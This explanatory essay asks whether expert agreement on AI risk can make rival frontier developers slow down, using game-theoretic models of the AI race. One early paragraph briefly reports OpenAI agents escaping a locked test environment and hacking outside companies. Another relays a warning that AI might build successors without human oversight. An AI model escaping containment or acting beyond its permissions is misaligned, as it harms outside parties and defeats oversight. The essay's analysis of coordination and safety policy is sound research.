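# Can expert agreement on AI risk make competing developers put safety first?

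## Expert agreement, rival developers and the race between them

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the best capability available at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and a larger group of Chinese companies follows some months behind. The leading developers are working towards advanced AI, which would match or exceed skilled people at most intellectual work, including AI research. Many AI researchers and several heads of these companies say that such systems could be catastrophic and that safety work should come first, but the companies and their governments continue to compete.

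Would rival developers act differently, before anyone has built advanced AI, if they agreed on how large the danger is or on what they owe to the people they might endanger? The leading developers all do some safety work, so "putting safety first" needs a fairly strict meaning here. It means accepting a disadvantage that a rival could exploit, such as holding back a finished model for more testing, or pacing, which is slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up.

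### Acting before the evidence is in

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the science that over 100 experts helped to produce, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Developers face much the same choice, but they also profit from waiting.

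Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, distinguish between catastrophes humanity could eventually recover from and existential ones it could not. Nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe and install better safeguards afterwards, so prevention has to come first, without waiting for proof of the danger. Grey and Segerie add that people disagree about how much attention such low-probability dangers deserve compared with the harms AI already causes.

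Developers therefore have to rely on forecasts and partial warnings. One such warning came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The incident is good evidence that agents can escape a test environment, but much weaker evidence about whether a far more capable system would do irreparable harm. Two well-informed people can be alarmed by it to different degrees.

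### Two kinds of agreement

Scientific agreement is shared expert judgement on facts, such as what could go wrong, how likely it is, and what would reduce the risk. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. Ethical agreement is shared judgement on what developers owe to others, including how much risk they may impose. An example would be agreement that no company may expose the public to a serious chance of death without the public's consent.

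People who agree on the facts about AI risk can still disagree on the ethics. The *International AI Safety Report* makes no specific policy recommendations, and its advisory panel, with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, endorses no regulatory approach. A reader could accept every finding in the report and still think that developers should continue their work.

The debate about China is a current example. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models six and a half months behind the best American ones, and argues for making sure that today's systems are safe before building more powerful ones, even if that means slowing down. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gives a similar figure of six to nine months but concludes that "every month counts". They may disagree partly about facts, such as what China would do if the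 United States slowed down. But they also disagree about whether a country should risk, on everyone else's behalf, an accident with its own systems or an authoritarian government building more powerful AI first.

Developers who share the same values can also act differently because they disagree about the size of the risk. Two company heads might both believe that nobody may risk strangers' lives for profit. If one thinks the danger is negligible, he can carry on with a clear conscience, while the other thinks it is large and stops. New evidence could bring them to agree. It would help much less if they already agreed on the odds but disagreed about whether those odds were acceptable.

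### Who is competing, and how close they are

In the United States, the main developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. China has more, including large technology companies (Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok) and younger specialists such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American "frontier champions" with a changing group of dozens in China. The number of developers matters for any agreement because a handful of companies can monitor one another far more easily than dozens can.

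Leads among the American companies can be very short. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In spring 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place from an OpenAI model, and OpenAI took it back sixteen days later. For the end of 2025, Epoch AI scored Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro at 154 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about three weeks later, at 152, with overlapping margins of error. The top score has been rising by 14 points a year, so two points are roughly seven weeks of progress. By late November 2026 a third company, Anthropic, had the leading public model on a different ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

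Chinese developers are further behind, though how far behind they seem depends heavily on the measure. In data ending in December 2025, Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. A more recent Epoch AI comparison, between Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, put the gap at six to seven months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The same article, from late November 2026, reports scores on the Artificial Analysis index of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, which put the Chinese models somewhat further behind.

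The race looks closer when measured in percentages. Bloomberg Intelligence put the top Chinese models only 3 per cent behind their US rivals in October, down from about 15 per cent earlier in 2026 (The Business Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, 2026). The figures come from the LiveBench test, on which DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. Stanford University's AI Index had found a gap of 2.7 per cent in the spring (Caixin Global, 2026). But two models can score almost the same on a test when both can answer most of its questions, and only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

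Public comparisons of any kind may also understate the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. The article adds two months to the American lead to account for this, which is a personal estimate. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes the Zhipu model as probably narrower than its American counterparts, though its benchmark scores are genuine.

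Months are a more useful unit for judging restraint, because they give a rough idea of how long a leader could hold back before a rival caught up. But Chinese developers move quickly partly because they follow American models, so today's gap is a poor guide to the gap under a slowdown. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the gap under a slowdown is the one that matters. The estimates still support the fairly firm conclusion that an American developer that paused alone for two months would risk losing its place to another American developer well before a Chinese one caught up.

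### What being first is thought to bring

Money is the most visible prize in the race. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours, partly because most of them give their best models away. Anthropic and OpenAI were each seeking a trillion-dollar valuation in their stock-market debuts, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). But the commercial advantage of having the best model is not secure. In a test of seven models that El Financiero describes, building the same online shop cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5 and $11.91 with Moonshot's Kimi K3, and most of the models produced a fully working site. One San Francisco start-up cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model.

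Governments care more about power. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race", and people who oppose slowing AI development worry that an authoritarian state could build history's most powerful technology.

The largest and most speculative prize is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors in a repeating loop. If the loop ran fast enough, whoever started it first might turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, and warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its successors without meaningful human oversight. Nobody knows whether a lead would compound in this way, but a developer that finds it plausible is under pressure to get there first. That pressure turns the competition into a race, because being first seems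 so valuable that each side is tempted to trade safety for speed.

### Why rivals who agree might still not slow down

An externality is a cost of one party's action that falls on others who did not choose it, such as smoke from a factory. Bengio and colleagues describe AI safety as a market failure of this type. Many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may have too little incentive to spend money on preventing them. For example, when someone uses an AI system to make non-consensual intimate images, the cost of developing the system does not include the harm to the victims. Liability law could make developers pay for some of this harm, but Bengio and colleagues think it unclear whether existing law can do so, because harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and many parties share the responsibility.

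Competition makes this worse. A company that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Bengio and colleagues see a similar trade-off between countries, particularly where a government believes that others are not adopting comparable measures. They say only that firms "may" face a disadvantage, and they note that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is limited evidence so far on how well these work in the long run. They also note that bad incentives and coordination problems persist even when evidence is available. This matters for expert agreement because, if they are right, better science would not be enough by itself.

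Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models of the race between developers. Suppose two developers each choose between a careful pace and a fast one. In one model, the prisoner's dilemma, each does better by going fast whatever the other does. A developer that goes fast wins the market if its rival is careful and avoids defeat if its rival is also fast. So both go fast, although both would have preferred to go carefully together. This is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

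A stag hunt is named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. A hunter does best to stay if he trusts the others to stay, and otherwise does best to go after the hare. For developers, this would mean that a careful pace is each one's best choice only when it trusts the other to be careful too. Mutual care and mutual haste are then both equilibria, and the developers can get stuck in haste, the worse of the two, simply because neither trusts the other.

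Commentators usually describe the race between AI developers as a prisoner's dilemma. In a 2026 petition, "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies urged Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development and acknowledged that no company could slow down alone. Axios called this a classic prisoner's dilemma because everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but whoever slows down alone risks defeat. That description fits a stag hunt equally well. The two games differ in what a developer would do if it were certain that its rivals were holding back. If it would race ahead anyway, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and the developer's rewards or penalties have to change. If it would hold back too, the game is a stag hunt, and verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement, might be enough.

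Scientific and ethical agreement could both change which game the developers are playing. Scientific agreement can persuade a developer that a reckless race would probably ruin it too. Ethical agreement can lead it to count losses that fall on other people, which it could otherwise ignore as externalities. Either change makes rushing to win less attractive, and a large enough change would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. But a developer that has changed its mind still does not know what its rival will do, which is one way to understand Grey and Segerie's warning that coordination can fail "even when everyone agrees on the problem".

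### The main positions

El Financiero reported that by October 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all backed some form of slowdown, but neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seemed willing to pursue one.

- Competition overrides agreement: developers who sincerely believe in the danger will still race, because holding back would hand the lead to someone else.
- Agreement can change behaviour: shared beliefs and norms alter what developers want, what they expect of one another, and what their employees and governments will put up with.
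- Agreement works only through enforceable rules: it matters because it helps to produce laws or treaties with checks and penalties, and achieves little without them.

One objection to all three is that experts do not really agree. On this view, they differ so widely about the size of the danger that surveys and joint statements give a false impression of consensus, and nobody has yet seen how rival developers would respond to real agreement.

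## The view that competition overrides agreement

On this view, developers can understand the danger, agree about it, and still cut safety, even if none of them is greedy or in denial. *Guardrails for the machine age*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, reports that Evan Hubinger puts the risk of human extinction within ten years above 10%. Hubinger leads alignment science (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) at Anthropic, one of the companies leading the race. The editorial blames a prisoner's dilemma, with extra pressure from the coming stock-market listings.

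The argument depends on only two claims about incentives. The first, made in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), is that building advanced AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. The second is that a catastrophe would harm everyone, whichever developer caused it, while the rewards of finishing first go mostly to the winner. A developer that holds back therefore lowers its own chance of winning and removes only part of the danger. Its rivals can reason the same way. According to Grey and Segerie, all the companies end up spending less on safety than they would prefer, and their relative positions stay about the same.

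### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers each choose between a careful pace and a fast one. To use invented figures, each values winning safely at 100, a safe win by its rival at 40, and a disaster at 0. They agree on every number, so they have no scientific disagreement.

If both developers are careful, each has an even chance of winning and the risk of disaster is 2%. Each can expect 98% of the average of 100 and 40, which is 68.6. If only one goes fast, its chance of winning rises to 90% and the risk of disaster to 20%. The fast developer can then expect 75.2 and the careful one 36.8. If both go fast, the odds are even again, the risk is 35%, and each can expect 45.5.

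A developer does better by going fast, whether its rival is careful (a payoff of 75.2 rather than 68.6) or fast (45.5 rather than 36.8). So both go fast and accept a 35% risk of disaster, although both would have preferred 2%. They care about the risk, but going fast against a careful rival raises a developer's chance of winning from 50% to 90%, which at these values outweighs the extra 18 percentage points of risk.

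If research convinces both developers that a single fast developer brings a 30% risk of disaster instead of 20%, going fast against a careful rival is worth 65.8, less than the 68.6 from staying careful, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. This change happens at a risk of about 27%. If the risk stays at 20% but each developer values a rival's safe win at 80, being careful is best whatever the rival does.

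| Own pace | Rival's pace | Starting figures | One fast developer brings 30% risk | Rival's safe win worth 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 68.6 | 68.6 | 88.2 |
| Fast | Careful | 75.2 | 65.8 | 78.4 |
| Careful | Fast | 36.8 | 32.2 | 65.6 |
| Fast | Fast | 45.5 | 45.5 | 58.5 |

The change in the risk is scientific, while the change in the value of a rival's win is mostly ethical. The scientific change still leaves developers needing to trust each other. A developer that is careful gains only 2.8 if its rival is careful too and loses 13.3 if its rival is fast, so being careful makes sense only if it is at least about 83% sure that its rival will be too. A supporter of the view could fairly say that no developer is that sure of any other.

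The ethical change removes the need for trust only if it is large enough. If each developer values a rival's win at between 56 and 62, the game is still a stag hunt, and the developers still need to trust each other. Both developers also have to adopt the new values. If only one does, it will be careful, but its rival will go fast, and the risk of disaster will be 20%.

Agreement that AI is dangerous may also fail to slow developers down, because their choice of pace depends on how much danger their own speed adds. Suppose experts discover that advanced AI has an extra one-in-two chance of ending in disaster however anyone behaves. Every figure in the starting column halves, but going fast is still the best choice for each developer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this logic furthest. In its model of a race between two powers, the shared catastrophe cancels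 out of each side's decision about whether to go first, and the fear that the other side will get there first dominates.

Taking advanced AI seriously can also make winning look more valuable. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a safety treaty was fanciful, because leaders in Washington and Beijing who believed in the technology enough to fear it would also see how much they stood to lose by coming second. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes this passage to dispute the arms-race argument. In the example, doubling the value of winning to 200 cancels the effect of the scientific change. Even with the risk at 30%, going fast against a careful rival is worth 128.8, compared with 117.6 for staying careful.

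### Capability, safety and enmity

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, gave this argument an early mathematical form, which later papers build on. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and picks a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. When μ is large, capability decides the race, and a team gains little by lowering its safety.

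A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. The two developers in the example above start with an enmity of 0.6, and the ethical change lowers it to 0.2.

Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows how capable any team is, itself included. If one team trims its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, because the prize is only any good if the project is safe. The cost is a higher risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in *n*. The gain and the cost balance at

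*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

and the risk of disaster is 1 minus this figure. If μ is at least as large as *e* × *n*, every team chooses complete safety.

More teams and more enmity therefore both make a disaster more likely. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out two cases in which the teams know more: one where each knows its own capability, and one where each knows everybody's. With μ set at 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

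| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, more information generally increases the danger. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks with safety, and when every team's capability is public, the leader takes such risks whenever the runner-up is close behind. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, making capabilities public can be safer than keeping them private. When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can also reduce the risk.

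In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to the first column, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which route would work. Developers today can see their positions in a public ranking, sometimes to within a few weeks of progress, so they have probably moved towards the last column. More openness about capabilities could help rivals check on one another, but it would also show them how close the race is.

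In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team already knows exactly how safety relates to disaster, so scientific agreement is complete, yet five hostile teams still run a risk of 60% or more. This is good support for the view that competition overrides agreement. But the model also leaves plenty of room for ethics to reduce the risk. Halving the enmity between five teams who know nothing of one another's capability cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues think people can reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

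The model makes several important simplifications. Each team makes a single choice without reacting to the others, and there are no agreements or fines. Only the winner can cause a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, points out that the model sets every firm's payoff to 0 after a disaster, which assumes that a disaster hurts all firms equally. A developer that expected to bear more of the blame than its rivals would have another reason to be careful.

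### More rivals, and the most reckless one

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a competition in which any developer can cause a catastrophe, whether or not it wins. The technology has a safe limit that nobody knows in advance, and each developer decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its own version. If any developer goes past the limit, everyone suffers the catastrophe. Otherwise, developers with looser restrictions have the stronger technology and are more likely to win.

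The risk then depends entirely on the least cautious player. Anyone more cautious loses ground without making the world any safer, and so does better to take the same risk as that player. In equilibrium all the players take the same risk, even if some fear the catastrophe far more than others, and only the least cautious player's preferences determine which levels of risk can last. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* makes the same point about AI development under the name of the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome. This case is a much harder test for expert agreement than the two-developer example, because persuading four developers out of five does not reduce the risk.

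In Polborn's most pessimistic result, all players drop all restrictions if a slightly stronger technology is almost certain to win, however little they value the prize compared with what they would lose in a catastrophe. If a slight advantage is less decisive, a safer equilibrium can exist alongside the reckless one. Polborn mentions an argument that players would naturally settle on the best equilibrium available, and notes that they would reach it if they moved in turn instead of all at once.

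The assumption that only the boldest developer affects the risk is extreme. Two careless developers are surely more dangerous than one, if only because they make different mistakes. So a developer that reduces the danger by being careful has some reason to stay careful.

Polborn also found that recklessness is greatest with two players. As more join, a small extra gamble becomes less likely to decide who wins, so each player gains less from it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which he co-wrote a year later, reaches nearly the opposite result. It assumes that each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending more on safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays the firm's AI and reduces its chance of being first. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so advanced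 AI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. The formula from Armstrong and colleagues suggests that this is partly because a team's precautions matter only if it wins, and it wins less often when it has more rivals.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can expect to benefit from achieving advanced AI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though whichever one achieves advanced AI can expect to lose from it.

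Some more invented figures show why that is rational. Suppose that advanced AI brings a 40% risk of disaster whoever builds it, that every firm loses 100 in a disaster, and that the winner gains 50 if there is no disaster. Winning is worth 60% of 50 minus 40% of 100, which is −10. A rival's win is worth −40, because the firm runs the same risk of disaster with no chance of the prize. Every firm would prefer that nobody built the technology, but if somebody is going to build it, each firm is 30 better off building it first.

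UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, suggests in an account of the paper that this could explain why some company heads warn about the technology while spending billions on it. The school adds that these executives' calls for regulation do not prove public spirit, because a firm may want common rules simply to relieve the pressure on it to sacrifice safety.

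The critical number also matters for policy. Extra resources always bring advanced AI closer. They raise the risk of doom in a crowded market but can lower it in a market with few firms, because firms spend some of the resources on safety. Limits on computing power, a common proposal for slowing AI, could therefore increase the risk when only a handful of firms compete.

Nobody knows whether the real industry is above or below the critical number, because that depends on how large the prize is compared with the harm of a disaster, which no one has measured. The model also assumes a trade-off between speed and safety. Some safety work makes a product more useful, for instance by making it follow users' instructions more reliably, so spending on it can also help a developer compete. The two Polborn papers reach different conclusions about whether extra rivals help or hurt because they make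 different assumptions about where the danger comes from, so the claim that more competitors mean more risk is plausible but not robust. In both papers, though, competing developers are less careful than a single developer would be.

### How much of the speed comes from the contest

Developers might race for reasons that have little to do with beating one another. They might be impatient for the benefits or ignore the danger to others. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to separate these motives in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Gan models three identical developers during a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

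Each of the three developers chooses what share of its computing power to put into making its AI more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and serving customers gets the rest. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower developer reaches each dangerous stage knowing more, though it also spends longer there. A catastrophe at any developer destroys all three businesses. Otherwise, one developer wins a commercial prize, and arriving early improves its chances. A developer one year ahead of two rivals who are tied with each other wins 55% of the time.

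The central quantity is what Gan calls the value of a month, *V*, which is how much danger one more month of delay removes. A rule that set the same pace for everyone, in the developers' joint interest, would accept another month of delay whenever *V* was at least *r*, the monthly rate at which they discount the future. A racing developer accepts the month only if

*V* ≥ *N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π

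where *N* is the number of developers, κ measures how much a month's head start matters, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. With Gan's figures the right-hand side is about 8.3% a month. Impatience supplies 0.25 points of this, and another 0.5 comes from each developer counting only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The contest for the prize supplies 7.5. Under the common rule the hurdle is 0.25%, so a racing developer demands 33 times as much safety in return for a month's delay.

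Gan then removes the motives from the model one at a time.

| Version of the race | Computing power spent on capability | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full race | 50% | 75% |
| Each developer counts all the danger it adds, but the contest remains | 3.1% | 33% |
| No contest, but each developer counts only its share of the danger | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

The takeoff period lasts 18 months in the full race and 69 months under the common rule. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between the two. If the developers already count all the danger they add, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap. The average over the two orders is 65%. The contest and the developers' neglect of some of that danger multiply each other's effects, so neither alone produces anything close to the full race.

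In the row most relevant to ethical agreement, developers count all the danger they add, including the harm their speed does to other developers. They still compete to win the same prize, but the risk falls from 75% to 33%. Even that is a modest kind of ethics, since Gan's developers care only about their businesses and give no weight to the lives of people outside the industry. A 33% risk is still catastrophic, as someone who thinks competition overrides agreement can reply, but it would be odd to say that competition had overridden a change that cut the risk by more than half.

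Gan's model suggests that convincing developers that AI is more dangerous might not slow them down. They would also have to believe that time spent on safety research reduces the danger. Gan varied how much each month of research improves safety. When the improvement is a quarter smaller than in the main version, the risk at the original pace rises to 86%. The developers nonetheless speed up, putting the maximum 95% of their computing power into capability, which raises the risk to 89%. They are less willing to delay because delay has become less useful to them.

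Better safety research does not solve the problem either. When a month of research produces a quarter more safety, the developers again go faster, which cancels part of the benefit. The same happens if all three have to devote 25% of their computing power to safety instead of 5%. They put the rest into capability, and the risk falls from 75% to 54%. With the same safety share and a common pace, it would be 4%. Gan therefore does not expect the race to slow under the White House Accord of September 2026, which includes audits but no limit on speed.

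The percentages depend on inputs Gan chose, so they are not estimates. Gan took the 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed that racing developers spend half of their computing power on capability, and set κ to produce that result. Gan acknowledges that the contest's large role in the formula comes mostly from these choices. With a starting risk of 25%, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap, and the average over the two orders drops to 44%. Below about 12%, the method breaks down because impatience and the uncounted danger alone push developers past the assumed pace. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10%. Those surveys ask a broader question than the risk of a full-speed takeoff, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they make it less certain that rivalry is the main cause of the race.

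The model also leaves out foreign competitors and income from customers. Each developer picks one pace and keeps to it, so none can respond when a rival pulls ahead or offers to slow down.

### When one developer slows down alone

If competition overrides agreement, a developer that slows down alone should achieve very little and lose a great deal. Models of this competition support that prediction less consistently than the usual comparison to a prisoner's dilemma suggests.

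Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can sometimes gain by committing to a slower, safer pace. According to UChicago Harris, competitors should respond by slowing down too, which can leave everyone better off. The committed firm gives up some of its chance of winning in return for a safer race. The commitment has to be convincing, because rivals who expect the firm to speed up again have no reason to slow down.

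Gan's figures are more discouraging. If one of the three developers slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their capability research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction if all three were bound to that pace. Mutual promises alone could not keep the developers to it, because each would gain by speeding up again.

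In Gan's model, whether rivals respond to one developer's small slowdown by easing off or speeding up depends on the number of developers and the size of the prize. With two developers, the rival always eases off. With three, rivals ease off only if the prize is worth more than three times the business each would keep anyway. With five, it has to be worth more than 15 times that business. Slowing down alone is therefore more promising between two close rivals than among many. This is one reason to care about the number of developers, even if its effect on the overall risk is unclear.

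In the two-developer example, a commitment helps only after opinions have changed. With the starting figures, a developer that binds itself to a careful pace just gives its rival 75.2. Once both believe that a single fast developer brings a 30% risk, the rival's best reply to a careful developer is to be careful too, so a binding first move would solve the problem of trust. The difficulty is making that move binding, or at least visible enough that the rival believes it.

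*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the claim that racing is best whatever the other side does, partly because racing makes the opponent more likely to race too. A payoff table that treats the rival's choice as fixed omits this effect. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), a paper for the think tank RAND, examines the United States and China and begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which each side sabotages the other. Repeated play, the threat of decisive new weapons and the option of striking first all make matters worse. But when Root adds the accumulating risks of misuse, loss of control and proliferation, conditions for cooperation can appear. In a model of firms by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, which Gan summarises, low risk likewise sustains a perpetual race and high risk rules it out. Danger can therefore affect the decision to race,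 although it may have to be both large and widely believed to do so.

A developer in Gan's race would do better if all three had to keep to a common pace, but it would refuse to adopt that pace alone. OpenAI showed something like this attitude in September 2026, when Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that the company wanted outside restraint. Later that month, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations discussed similar appeals from rival companies but thought the industry's competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely.

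## The view that agreement can change what developers do

A developer can have reasons to slow down even when no law requires it. The people who run it may fear for their own lives, its engineers may prefer to work somewhere more careful, customers may pay more for a safer product, and a rival may offer to hold back as long as the developer does too. On this view, each reason grows stronger as more people agree about the danger.

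### Fear for one's own life

An AI system that killed everyone would kill the heads of AI companies too, so a developer that really believes in this danger has a selfish reason to slow down. A factory owner, by contrast, can escape the factory's smoke by moving away.

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts works through this argument in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She compares three games in which two players each own 10 units of goods and can spend 1 unit on building. A player who builds alone takes everything the other has. The first game is an ordinary arms race, in which building carries no risk of destroying the players' goods. In the second, if either player builds, both lose everything. In the third, there is a 50% chance of that happening. The table gives one player's payoffs.

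| Own choice | Rival's choice | Arms race | Certain disaster | Even chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Build | −1 | −11 | −6 |
| Build | Hold back | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Hold back | Build | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Hold back | Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On Grace's figures, the arms race is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of disaster is below 45%. Above that, it becomes a stag hunt, in which holding back is better only if the rival also holds back. Above 90%, holding back is better whatever the rival does. Grace made the figures up, so the exact percentages mean little.

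*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* gives a more general rule. If winning is worth *W* and a disaster costs *D*, building while the rival holds back pays only when the chance of disaster is below

*W* / (*W* + *D*)

The threshold is 10% if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. How bad it would be to lose to the rival doesn't affect the threshold, because if both developers hold back, nobody builds advanced AI and so neither loses. It did matter in the earlier two-developer example, where the careful developers still built advanced AI and one of them still lost.

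Self-preservation can also give developers a reason to press ahead. A reader of the post commented that a company head might expect advanced AI to save him from dying of old age. If he therefore values winning as much as he fears a disaster, the threshold rises to 50%. The post's author conceded that company heads might well think like this. But the objection is stronger against a permanent halt than against pacing, because somebody who hopes to live for centuries loses little by waiting two more years for a safer attempt, unless he is already old or ill.

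Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people can race even when it is not in their interest. This is her reply to a simpler objection, that developers plainly are racing, whatever they should do in theory. She imagines chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Similarly, several cities might each hurry to drag a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers. If developers are making this kind of mistake, better information could correct it. As an example of coordination through information alone, Grace notes that almost nobody eats sand. This takes no treaty, because people only need to know that eating sand would be bad for them.

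Ignorance of the risk does not seem to explain the AI race very well. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both put the risk of disaster at 10% or more. Someone who holds that estimate, and thinks a disaster would be at least nine times as bad as winning would be good, is already in a stag hunt or on the edge of one. Such a person lacks confidence that the other developers will also put safety first.

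Some remarks at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 fit this reading. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said he thought so. Amodei agreed that he would prefer it, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. These answers are only weak evidence, since it is easy to say what one would do in a situation nobody expects to arise.

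Grace's friends gave her a harder objection. If a rival with worse values is going to build advanced AI anyway, racing might still be worth it even if it will probably end in death, because the winner would control the whole future in the few cases where people survive.

Grace replies with a model in which one side should go as slowly as possible even though its opponent puts everything into speed. In it, unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future, and the opponent is somewhat more likely to waste a good outcome. Putting all its effort into safety cuts the careful side's chance of winning from 50% to zero. But half of that safety work also benefits the opponent, and making the opponent half safe is worth more than an even chance of winning with an unsafe system. This works only if the opponent uses the research. Grace says that her models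 are flawed and that the best speed depends on many uncertain inputs. They refute the claim that a racing opponent always makes racing the best selfish choice, but they do not establish that slowing down is right.

Fear of catastrophe is probably least likely to restrain developers who are behind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, models two states that each either pause or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both think that losing control would be harmful enough, each pauses out of self-interest. At some lower levels of harm, only the leader pauses, because the state behind sees a chance to overtake it. A company in third or fourth place would face the same temptation. But Roussel and colleagues also find that moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) makes pausing rational in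 more cases, since neither state can be sure that racing would succeed.

### Recruits, rivals and reputation

Self-preservation affects only developers who are convinced of the danger themselves, but concern for reputation can also affect a sceptical developer, as long as the people it depends on are convinced. Grace points out that people follow many norms without sharing the reasons for them. For example, people who find Victorian clothes more attractive than modern ones still do not wear them to work, because it would look strange. If building AI recklessly came to seem shameful, a sceptical company head might avoid it for similar reasons.

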